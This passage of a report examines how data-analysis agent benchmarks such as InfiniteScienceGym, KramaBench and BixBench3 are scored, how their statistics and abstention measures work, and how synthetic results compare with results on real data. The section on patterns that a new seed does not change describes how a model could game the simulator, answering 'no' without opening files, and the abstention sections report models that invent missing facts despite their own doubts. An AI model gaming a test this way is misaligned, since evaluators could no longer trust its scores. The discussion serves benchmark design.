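1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the accuracy and n the number of questions. For GPT-5.4, with p = 0.492 and n = 500, this gives ±4.4 points. The published figure is what one gets by dividing by n instead of its square root, since 1.96 × 0.5/500 is about 0.2%. An interval that narrow would really take about 240,000 questions.

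| Model | Accuracy on templates (%) | Recalculated interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2 | ±4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.7 | ±4.3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 29.7 | ±4.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 26.5 | ±3.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 24.2 | ±3.8 |

The gap of at least 14 points between the commercial and open-weight models is far too large to be due to chance. But the intervals for all three open-weight models include 27.8%, so none is clearly better or worse than always replying "not possible".

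Some of the accuracies don't correspond to a whole number of questions. For instance, 43.7% of 500 is 218.5. The scores may be averages of several runs, or some responses may be missing. Averaging runs reduces the error from randomness in a model's answers, but not the error from sampling these particular 500 questions.

GPT-5.4's lead of 5.5 points over Claude is harder to judge. Both models answered the same questions, so the margin of error on the difference depends on how many questions only one of them got right. With 150 such questions, the margin would be 4.8 points and the lead would be statistically significant, but with 200 or more it wouldn't be. If the models had answered separate sets of questions, the margin would be about 6.2 points and the lead could be chance. Publishing each model's result on every question would let readers check whether the lead is significant.

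Bentham and Srikumar chose the sample size to detect a standardised difference of 0.2 between two models, which is roughly 11 percentage points if the models disagree on about 30% of questions. The sample was not meant to separate models this close together.

Sampling error also depends on how many repositories the questions come from. Bentham and Srikumar drew theirs from a pool covering 500 repositories, so few questions come from the same one. A builder who asked 50 questions about each of ten repositories would get a less precise estimate, because an agent that misreads one repository's folder structure may get many of the questions about that repository wrong. With a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same repository, those 500 questions would give about as much precision as 85 independent ones, and the interval would widen to about ±11 points.

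### Which figures to report

A single accuracy figure does not show most of these problems. The table lists the figures a builder should publish. For figures that describe an agent, it also gives estimates for GPT-5.4.

| Figure | Example from InfiniteScienceGym | Failure it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on answerable questions | 37% | The agent uses the wrong files or rows, or miscalculates |
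| Abstention recall | 82% | It invents answers that the data don't contain |
| Abstentions on answerable questions | 7% | It gives up when there is an answer |
| Risk | 63% | Many of the numbers that users receive are wrong |
| Penalised score with c = 1 | 3% | It answers when it is too unsure |
| Best score without opening a file | 31% | The benchmark rewards a fixed reply |
| 95% interval for overall accuracy | ±4.4 points | The ranking may be due to chance |

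The table uses the rate of abstention on answerable questions in place of abstention precision, because precision depends on the share of questions that are unanswerable. If models know the subject from training, the builder should add EGA, which detects answers given from memory. If the questions come in matched pairs, paired accuracy will show whether an agent abstains without regard to the evidence.

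## Judging what a score says about real scientific analysis

A score on simulated files helps a laboratory choose an agent only if agents that do well on the simulation also do well on real data.

### What real files add

Real files contain conventions that nobody has written down. *KramaBench* (Lai, Vitagliano et al., 2025) has 104 tasks drawn from published studies and reports in six fields, including astronomy and wildfire prevention, with about 1,700 real files. In one task, the agent must find how often bacteria exceeded the limit at a certain beach in the summer of 2016, which requires realising that an "M" among the measurements stands for a missing value. In another, it must count the beaches that stayed safe from 2002 to 2023. The column of beach names also contains the sampling spot, so "Cliff Pond (DCR) @ Main" is a spot at Cliff Pond, not a separate beach. Both kinds of agent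 that Lai and colleagues examined on this task failed to count the beaches correctly.

InfiniteScienceGym hardly tests this skill, because its templates give exact column names and its simulator fills each column by a fixed rule. It puts more weight on finding the right files, which seems to be a smaller part of the difficulty in KramaBench. The best agent on KramaBench in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in smolagents, scored 50% when it had to search all the files from a scientific field and 59% when given only the relevant ones.

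Real data also let agents use prior knowledge. For about 20 KramaBench tasks, Lai and colleagues replaced real names and numbers with invented ones, choosing the replacements so that a correct analysis would still work. Three models in smolagents scored 40%, 50% and 55% on the original files but only 20%, 30% and 30% on the altered ones. However, accuracy barely changed when Zhang and Li replaced gene names with codes. The KramaBench result rests on few tasks and old models, and invented place names can also hide geographic information that a good analyst would use. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a score on familiar data will hold for a laboratory's unpublished data.

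*Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on real data with artificial faults. Ma and colleagues interviewed six companies that build data agents, then damaged 17 public datasets to reproduce the problems the companies described. The same book might be "bid_123" in one table and "bref_123" in another, and a contract's value might be "1.5M" in one row and "one million five hundred thousand dollars" in the next. Ma and colleagues computed the correct answers before damaging the data. Their Data Agent Benchmark (DAB) has 104 questions, and the best of three agents, GPT-5.5, answered 57% correctly.

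Among DAB runs that finished with a wrong answer, 57% had a sound plan but carried it out incorrectly, 31% had a faulty plan, and only 11% used the wrong data. In InfiniteScienceGym, by contrast, filtering errors were common in every model, but the two benchmarks' error categories don't correspond. In one DAB dataset, a search for "MALE" also matched "FEMALE". Ma and colleagues call this a text extraction failure, while Bentham and Srikumar might have called it a filtering error. A language model assigned the DAB labels, and a human reviewer fully agreed with it on only 20 of 30 runs.

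The tasks in *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) are the furthest from those in InfiniteScienceGym. An agent gets the raw data from a published biology study, 67 GB on average, and has to reproduce the study's main result files. There are 20 studies and 138 files to reproduce, and an attempt at one study took 6.8 hours on average. Agents reproduced 37% of the results when the raw data was under 50 GB, but 10% when it was over 100 GB. They also did worst on results three or more steps from the raw data (24%), but better on results two steps away (44%) than one step away (30%), so errors don't simply build up with each step.

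A benchmark with more realistic data isn't necessarily more realistic in other ways. BixBench3 tells the agent which methods to use, because another valid method could give a different result and be marked wrong. GeneBench-Pro uses synthetic data but leaves the choice of method to the agent. Every question in DAB and KramaBench has a known answer, so neither benchmark measures whether an agent recognises when a question has no answer.

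### Do synthetic and real data rank agents alike?

Nobody seems to have compared how agents rank on InfiniteScienceGym with how they rank on real files. For synthetic data more generally, published scores for four models on both GeneBench-Pro and BixBench3 allow a rough comparison.

| Model | GeneBench-Pro, synthetic (%) | BixBench3, real (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.7 | 48.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.0 | 46.0 |
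| GPT-5.5 | 12.0 | 43.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8.1 | 42.1 |

The models rank in the same order on both benchmarks, which would happen by chance once in 24 times. However, the BixBench3 scores are within six points of each other and come from only 20 studies, so a different choice of studies could easily change the order. Sol also passed three and a half times as often as Flash on GeneBench-Pro's synthetic problems but reproduced only 14% more of the real results, so someone who saw only the GeneBench-Pro scores would expect a much larger difference in practice.

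Evidence from other kinds of task is mixed. *Toward Sustainable AI Deployment* (2026) tested models on 520 supply-chain tasks, 33 of which used real retail data. The models ranked the same on these 33 as on the rest, but all 33 were about forecasting demand. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) reports that models recognised natural and synthetic contradictions between documents equally well, but only 27 of the contradictions were natural. Its equivalence test also allowed a difference of up to 0.2, so a fairly large gap could have counted as equivalent.

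*Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) tested question answering from documents and found that synthetic and human-written questions mostly agreed on which retrieval settings worked best for a given model, but disagreed substantially on which model was best. One possible reason is that GPT-4o wrote the synthetic questions, which may have suited its own style. InfiniteScienceGym shows no obvious sign of this bias, since Qwen3 4B helped generate the repositories and still did badly. Even so, a synthetic benchmark is probably more reliable for choosing between two prompts for one model than for choosing between two models.

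A benchmark builder could test this directly by running a dozen agents on both InfiniteScienceGym and KramaBench. The builder should ideally compare the rankings separately for each question type. *Can LLMs Reason Structurally?* (2025) made this kind of comparison between synthetic puzzles about data structures and a benchmark of real tables, and found that rankings on some puzzle types matched the real-table ranking better than others. An overall ranking can also hide differences between skills. In Ai2's *AstaBench update spring 2026* (2026), GPT-5.5 led in data analysis, while Claude models had the top overall results.

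### Patterns that a new seed doesn't change

A new seed gives new files, so an agent can't have memorised the answers. But the simulator still generates every repository the same way, and Bentham and Srikumar warn that future models could exploit its regularities.

One regularity is that any two independent variables are unrelated, because the simulator draws each one separately. A valid chi-square test at the 0.01 level will therefore find a relationship between them only by chance, about 1% of the time. If a question asks whether the test finds one, an agent that had learned this could answer "no" without opening the file and be right about 99% of the time. This wouldn't work for dependent variables, which the simulator computes from the others. A benchmark builder can remove the shortcut by making some independent variables correlated and balancing the number of "yes" and "no" answers.

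*Argo-Bench* (2026) generates a company's data warehouse, with about 7.5 billion rows, from a seed. It publishes one warehouse and reports results on another that is kept private. Keeping the test seed secret protects against memorised answers, but a model trained on the public warehouse could still learn patterns that the generator repeats in the private one.

To detect such learning, a builder has to change the generator. The builder could use a different language model to write the projects, draw columns from other distributions, and hold back some question templates. If an agent does well on new seeds but much worse on the changed generator, it has probably learned the original generator's patterns. The changed version might just be harder, though, so the builder should also check that a model released before the benchmark scores about the same on both versions.

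### How far abstention moves

An agent's abstention score depends on what the benchmark offers and rewards. BixBench, an earlier benchmark of questions about real biological data, has a multiple-choice version with an optional extra choice, "Insufficient information to answer". *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) gives these accuracies:

| Agent | With the option to decline (%) | Without it (%) |
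|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21 | 33 |
| Claude | 25 | 40 |
| BioAgent Deep Research | 55.1 | 64.4 |

Each question has an expert's reference answer, so an agent presumably gets no credit for declining. The lower scores therefore show how many points agents lose by declining, not how well they recognise missing data. If each question had four choices besides the option to decline, and GPT-4o guessed at random whenever it would otherwise have declined, its 12-point gain would mean that it had declined about half the questions. The last row isn't comparable with the others because BioAgent never decided whether to pick the option to decline. It wrote a free-form answer, and a second model that couldn't see the analysis matched that answer to one of the choices.

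Models may also fail to abstain after identifying the problem. AbstentionBench found doubts in the reasoning text that were missing from the final answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) investigated the cause in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*. They gave five open-weight reasoning models 1,000 mathematics problems with flaws such as a deleted fact, and told them to reply "I don't know" if a problem couldn't be solved. The models often invented the missing fact or kept reasoning until they reached the 10,000-token limit.

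Liu, Liu and colleagues then interrupted the models' reasoning at several points and asked for an answer. In more than half of the runs that had never finished, the model correctly abstained at one of these points. A run with many interruptions has many chances to abstain, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. They also asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable, but that request reveals the correct answer.

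Their other test is more convincing. They trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activations whether a problem was solvable. By the end of the reasoning, the classifier was right more than 80% of the time for most models, compared with 50% for guessing. It may partly be detecting doubts the model had already written down, but either way the information was available before the model gave its answer.

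#### Training on one problem

Li and Gu changed this behaviour by training Qwen3 models on a single example, the payphone problem with no initial rate. The method uses two copies of the same model. Both get the problem, but only the second also gets the two-sentence instruction about abstaining. The first copy writes 32 attempts, and at each token the training measures how far its predictions are from those of the second copy:

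D = Σ p(v) × log(p(v) / q(v))

p(v) is the probability that the first copy gives to v as the next token, q(v) is the probability that the second copy gives it, and the sum covers every possible token. The training adjusts the first copy to reduce the average D, while the second stays fixed. Li and Gu repeat this ten times without supplying any correct answers. The table gives the results, in per cent, on 744 new questions.

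| Model | Abstained when unanswerable | Correct when answerable | Abstained when answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47.0 | 90.6 | 0.0 |
| With the instruction | 74.8 | 90.3 | 0.6 |
| After training, no instruction | 86.1 | 87.1 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.8 | 92.1 | 0.0 |
| With the instruction | 78.7 | 90.0 | 0.0 |
| After training, no instruction | 85.9 | 89.1 | 2.6 |

Abstention didn't improve when Li and Gu put the missing rate back into the training problem, so the gain depended on the rate being missing. Training on the incomplete problem had little effect on the internal signal that separates solvable from unsolvable problems. But when Qwen3-4B noted in its reasoning that information was missing, it went on to answer anyway in only 4.5% of cases, down from 42.7% before training.

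The trained 4B model abstained more, but its accuracy on answerable questions was 3.5 points lower. The training raises plain accuracy across all questions only if more than about 8% of them are unanswerable. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) describes a similar trade-off, in which the training method that led to the most reliable refusal of unanswerable questions also led to the lowest precision.

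A difference in abstention between two agents may therefore come from brief training, and the next version of either agent could reverse it. A builder can learn more by varying the instruction. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) used four versions that differed only in how strongly they encouraged refusal. Plotting correct against unnecessary abstentions for each version would show whether one agent is better at recognizing when to abstain or just more cautious.

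#### Would the gain carry over to files?

Li and Gu tested mathematics, history and science questions, in which the model can find the gap by reading the text. With data files, training an agent to act on a gap won't help if it never finds the gap, and weaker agents on InfiniteScienceGym often failed before that point. The benchmark's prompt also includes an instruction to abstain, which would provide part of the benefit of training. Nobody appears to have tested the trained models on files, although Qwen3-4B is small enough that this would take little compute.

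Research on agents with a search tool suggests that an instruction may have less effect when tools are involved. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) gave agents unanswerable questions and compared two remedies, an instruction in the prompt and a search tool that explicitly refuses when it has no relevant result.

| Agents | Neither (% abstained) | Instruction (%) | Tool refuses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
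| Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.4 | 32.3 | 83.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 | 1.4 | 17.3 | 3.2 |

The instruction added 8 points for the first group and 16 for the second, compared with 28 for Qwen3-4B in Li and Gu's test. Another agent, Search-R1, whose training had never rewarded the answer "unknown", abstained less than 1% of the time even when the tool refused.

For data files, the equivalent of a refusal would be a tool returning "no rows match these filters" instead of an empty table. That message alone could produce quite different abstention scores on two benchmarks with identical questions, so benchmark builders should publish the exact wording of what their tools return.

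#### Training on an unlimited generator

InfiniteScienceGym could also supply training data. Each seed gives about 32 questions, so about 31,000 seeds would give roughly a million questions with exact answers. A developer could reward a model for each correct answer or abstention.

The model might learn to filter files more carefully, to abstain on empty selections, or to recognise patterns specific to the simulator, and any of these would raise its score on new seeds. In tests of models trained on synthetic graph problems, *Generalizable LLM Learning of Graph Synthetic Data with Post-training Alignment* (2025) found a correlation of −0.336 between performance on the synthetic tasks and on real-world ones. This result may not hold for files and tables, but it is a reason not to assume that the gains transfer to real analysis.

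After such training, a high score would mean little without a test on real data, as Bentham and Srikumar recognise. A low score would still be informative, because an agent that can't count rows correctly after a million practice questions is unlikely to do better on a laboratory's files.

### How current are the scores?

InfiniteScienceGym's published results date from April 2026 and cover GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. No results for newer models seem to be available, but agents have improved on other data-analysis benchmarks.

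*Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) reports KramaBench scores of 82.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 81.0% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with a best score of 50% in 2025. These figures include partial credit. For some numerical answers the score is 1/(1 + e), where e is the error as a fraction of the correct value, so an answer twice the correct value still earns half a point. The tasks and reference solutions have also been public since 2025, so newer models may have been trained on them. Neither partial credit nor exposure in training is likely to explain the whole rise.

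BixBench scores rose even more. Agents in the original study answered about 17–21% of the benchmark's open questions correctly. *Skill-Augmented Frontier Agents Nearly Saturate BixBench-Verified-50* reports 88% for GPT-5.4 and 84% for Claude Opus 4.7 on a 50-question version in which other researchers had removed or rewritten ambiguous questions. The models, their supporting instructions and the questions all changed, so the rise doesn't measure progress in the models alone. It suggests that faulty questions made earlier agents look worse than they were, and the same could be true of InfiniteScienceGym.

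Progress on whole studies is slower. The top score on Edison Scientific's *BixBench3* (2026) rose from 48.0% in August to 52.3% in October, when Gemini 4 Argon took first place.

| Benchmark | Data | Earlier best (%) | Latest best (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KramaBench | Real files | 50 (2025) | 82 (October 2026) |
| BixBench | Real biological data | 21 (original questions) | 88 (50 revised questions) |
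| DAB | Real data with added faults | – | 57 (GPT-5.5) |
| BixBench3 | Raw data from whole studies | 48 (August 2026) | 52 (October 2026) |
| InfiniteScienceGym | Synthetic files | 49 (April 2026) | – |

Readers should check a benchmark's version as well as the date. The DAB web page from UC Berkeley's EPIC Data Lab and Hasura PromptQL describes an earlier release with 54 questions on 12 datasets. Scores on that release aren't comparable with scores on the current 104 questions.

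Companies' own tests can point to weaknesses worth investigating, but they are weaker evidence. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page lists a spreadsheet test, GDP.xlsx, on which Gemini 4 Argon scored 38.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 30.3% and GPT-6 Astra 22.9%. If these scores hold up, professional spreadsheets are still much harder for these models than KramaBench's tasks. A laboratory that works mainly in Excel could test the models on a few of its own workbooks before relying on either benchmark.

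GPT-5.4's score of 49.2% is probably lower than today's best agents would get, but we can't reliably calculate by how much, partly because some of InfiniteScienceGym's answer keys and grading rules are faulty. Rerunning the benchmark would be better than extrapolating, and it would take little compute. At GPT-5.4's average of 24,000 tokens per question, all 500 questions would take about 12 million tokens, roughly an eighth of what agents used on average for one BixBench3 study.
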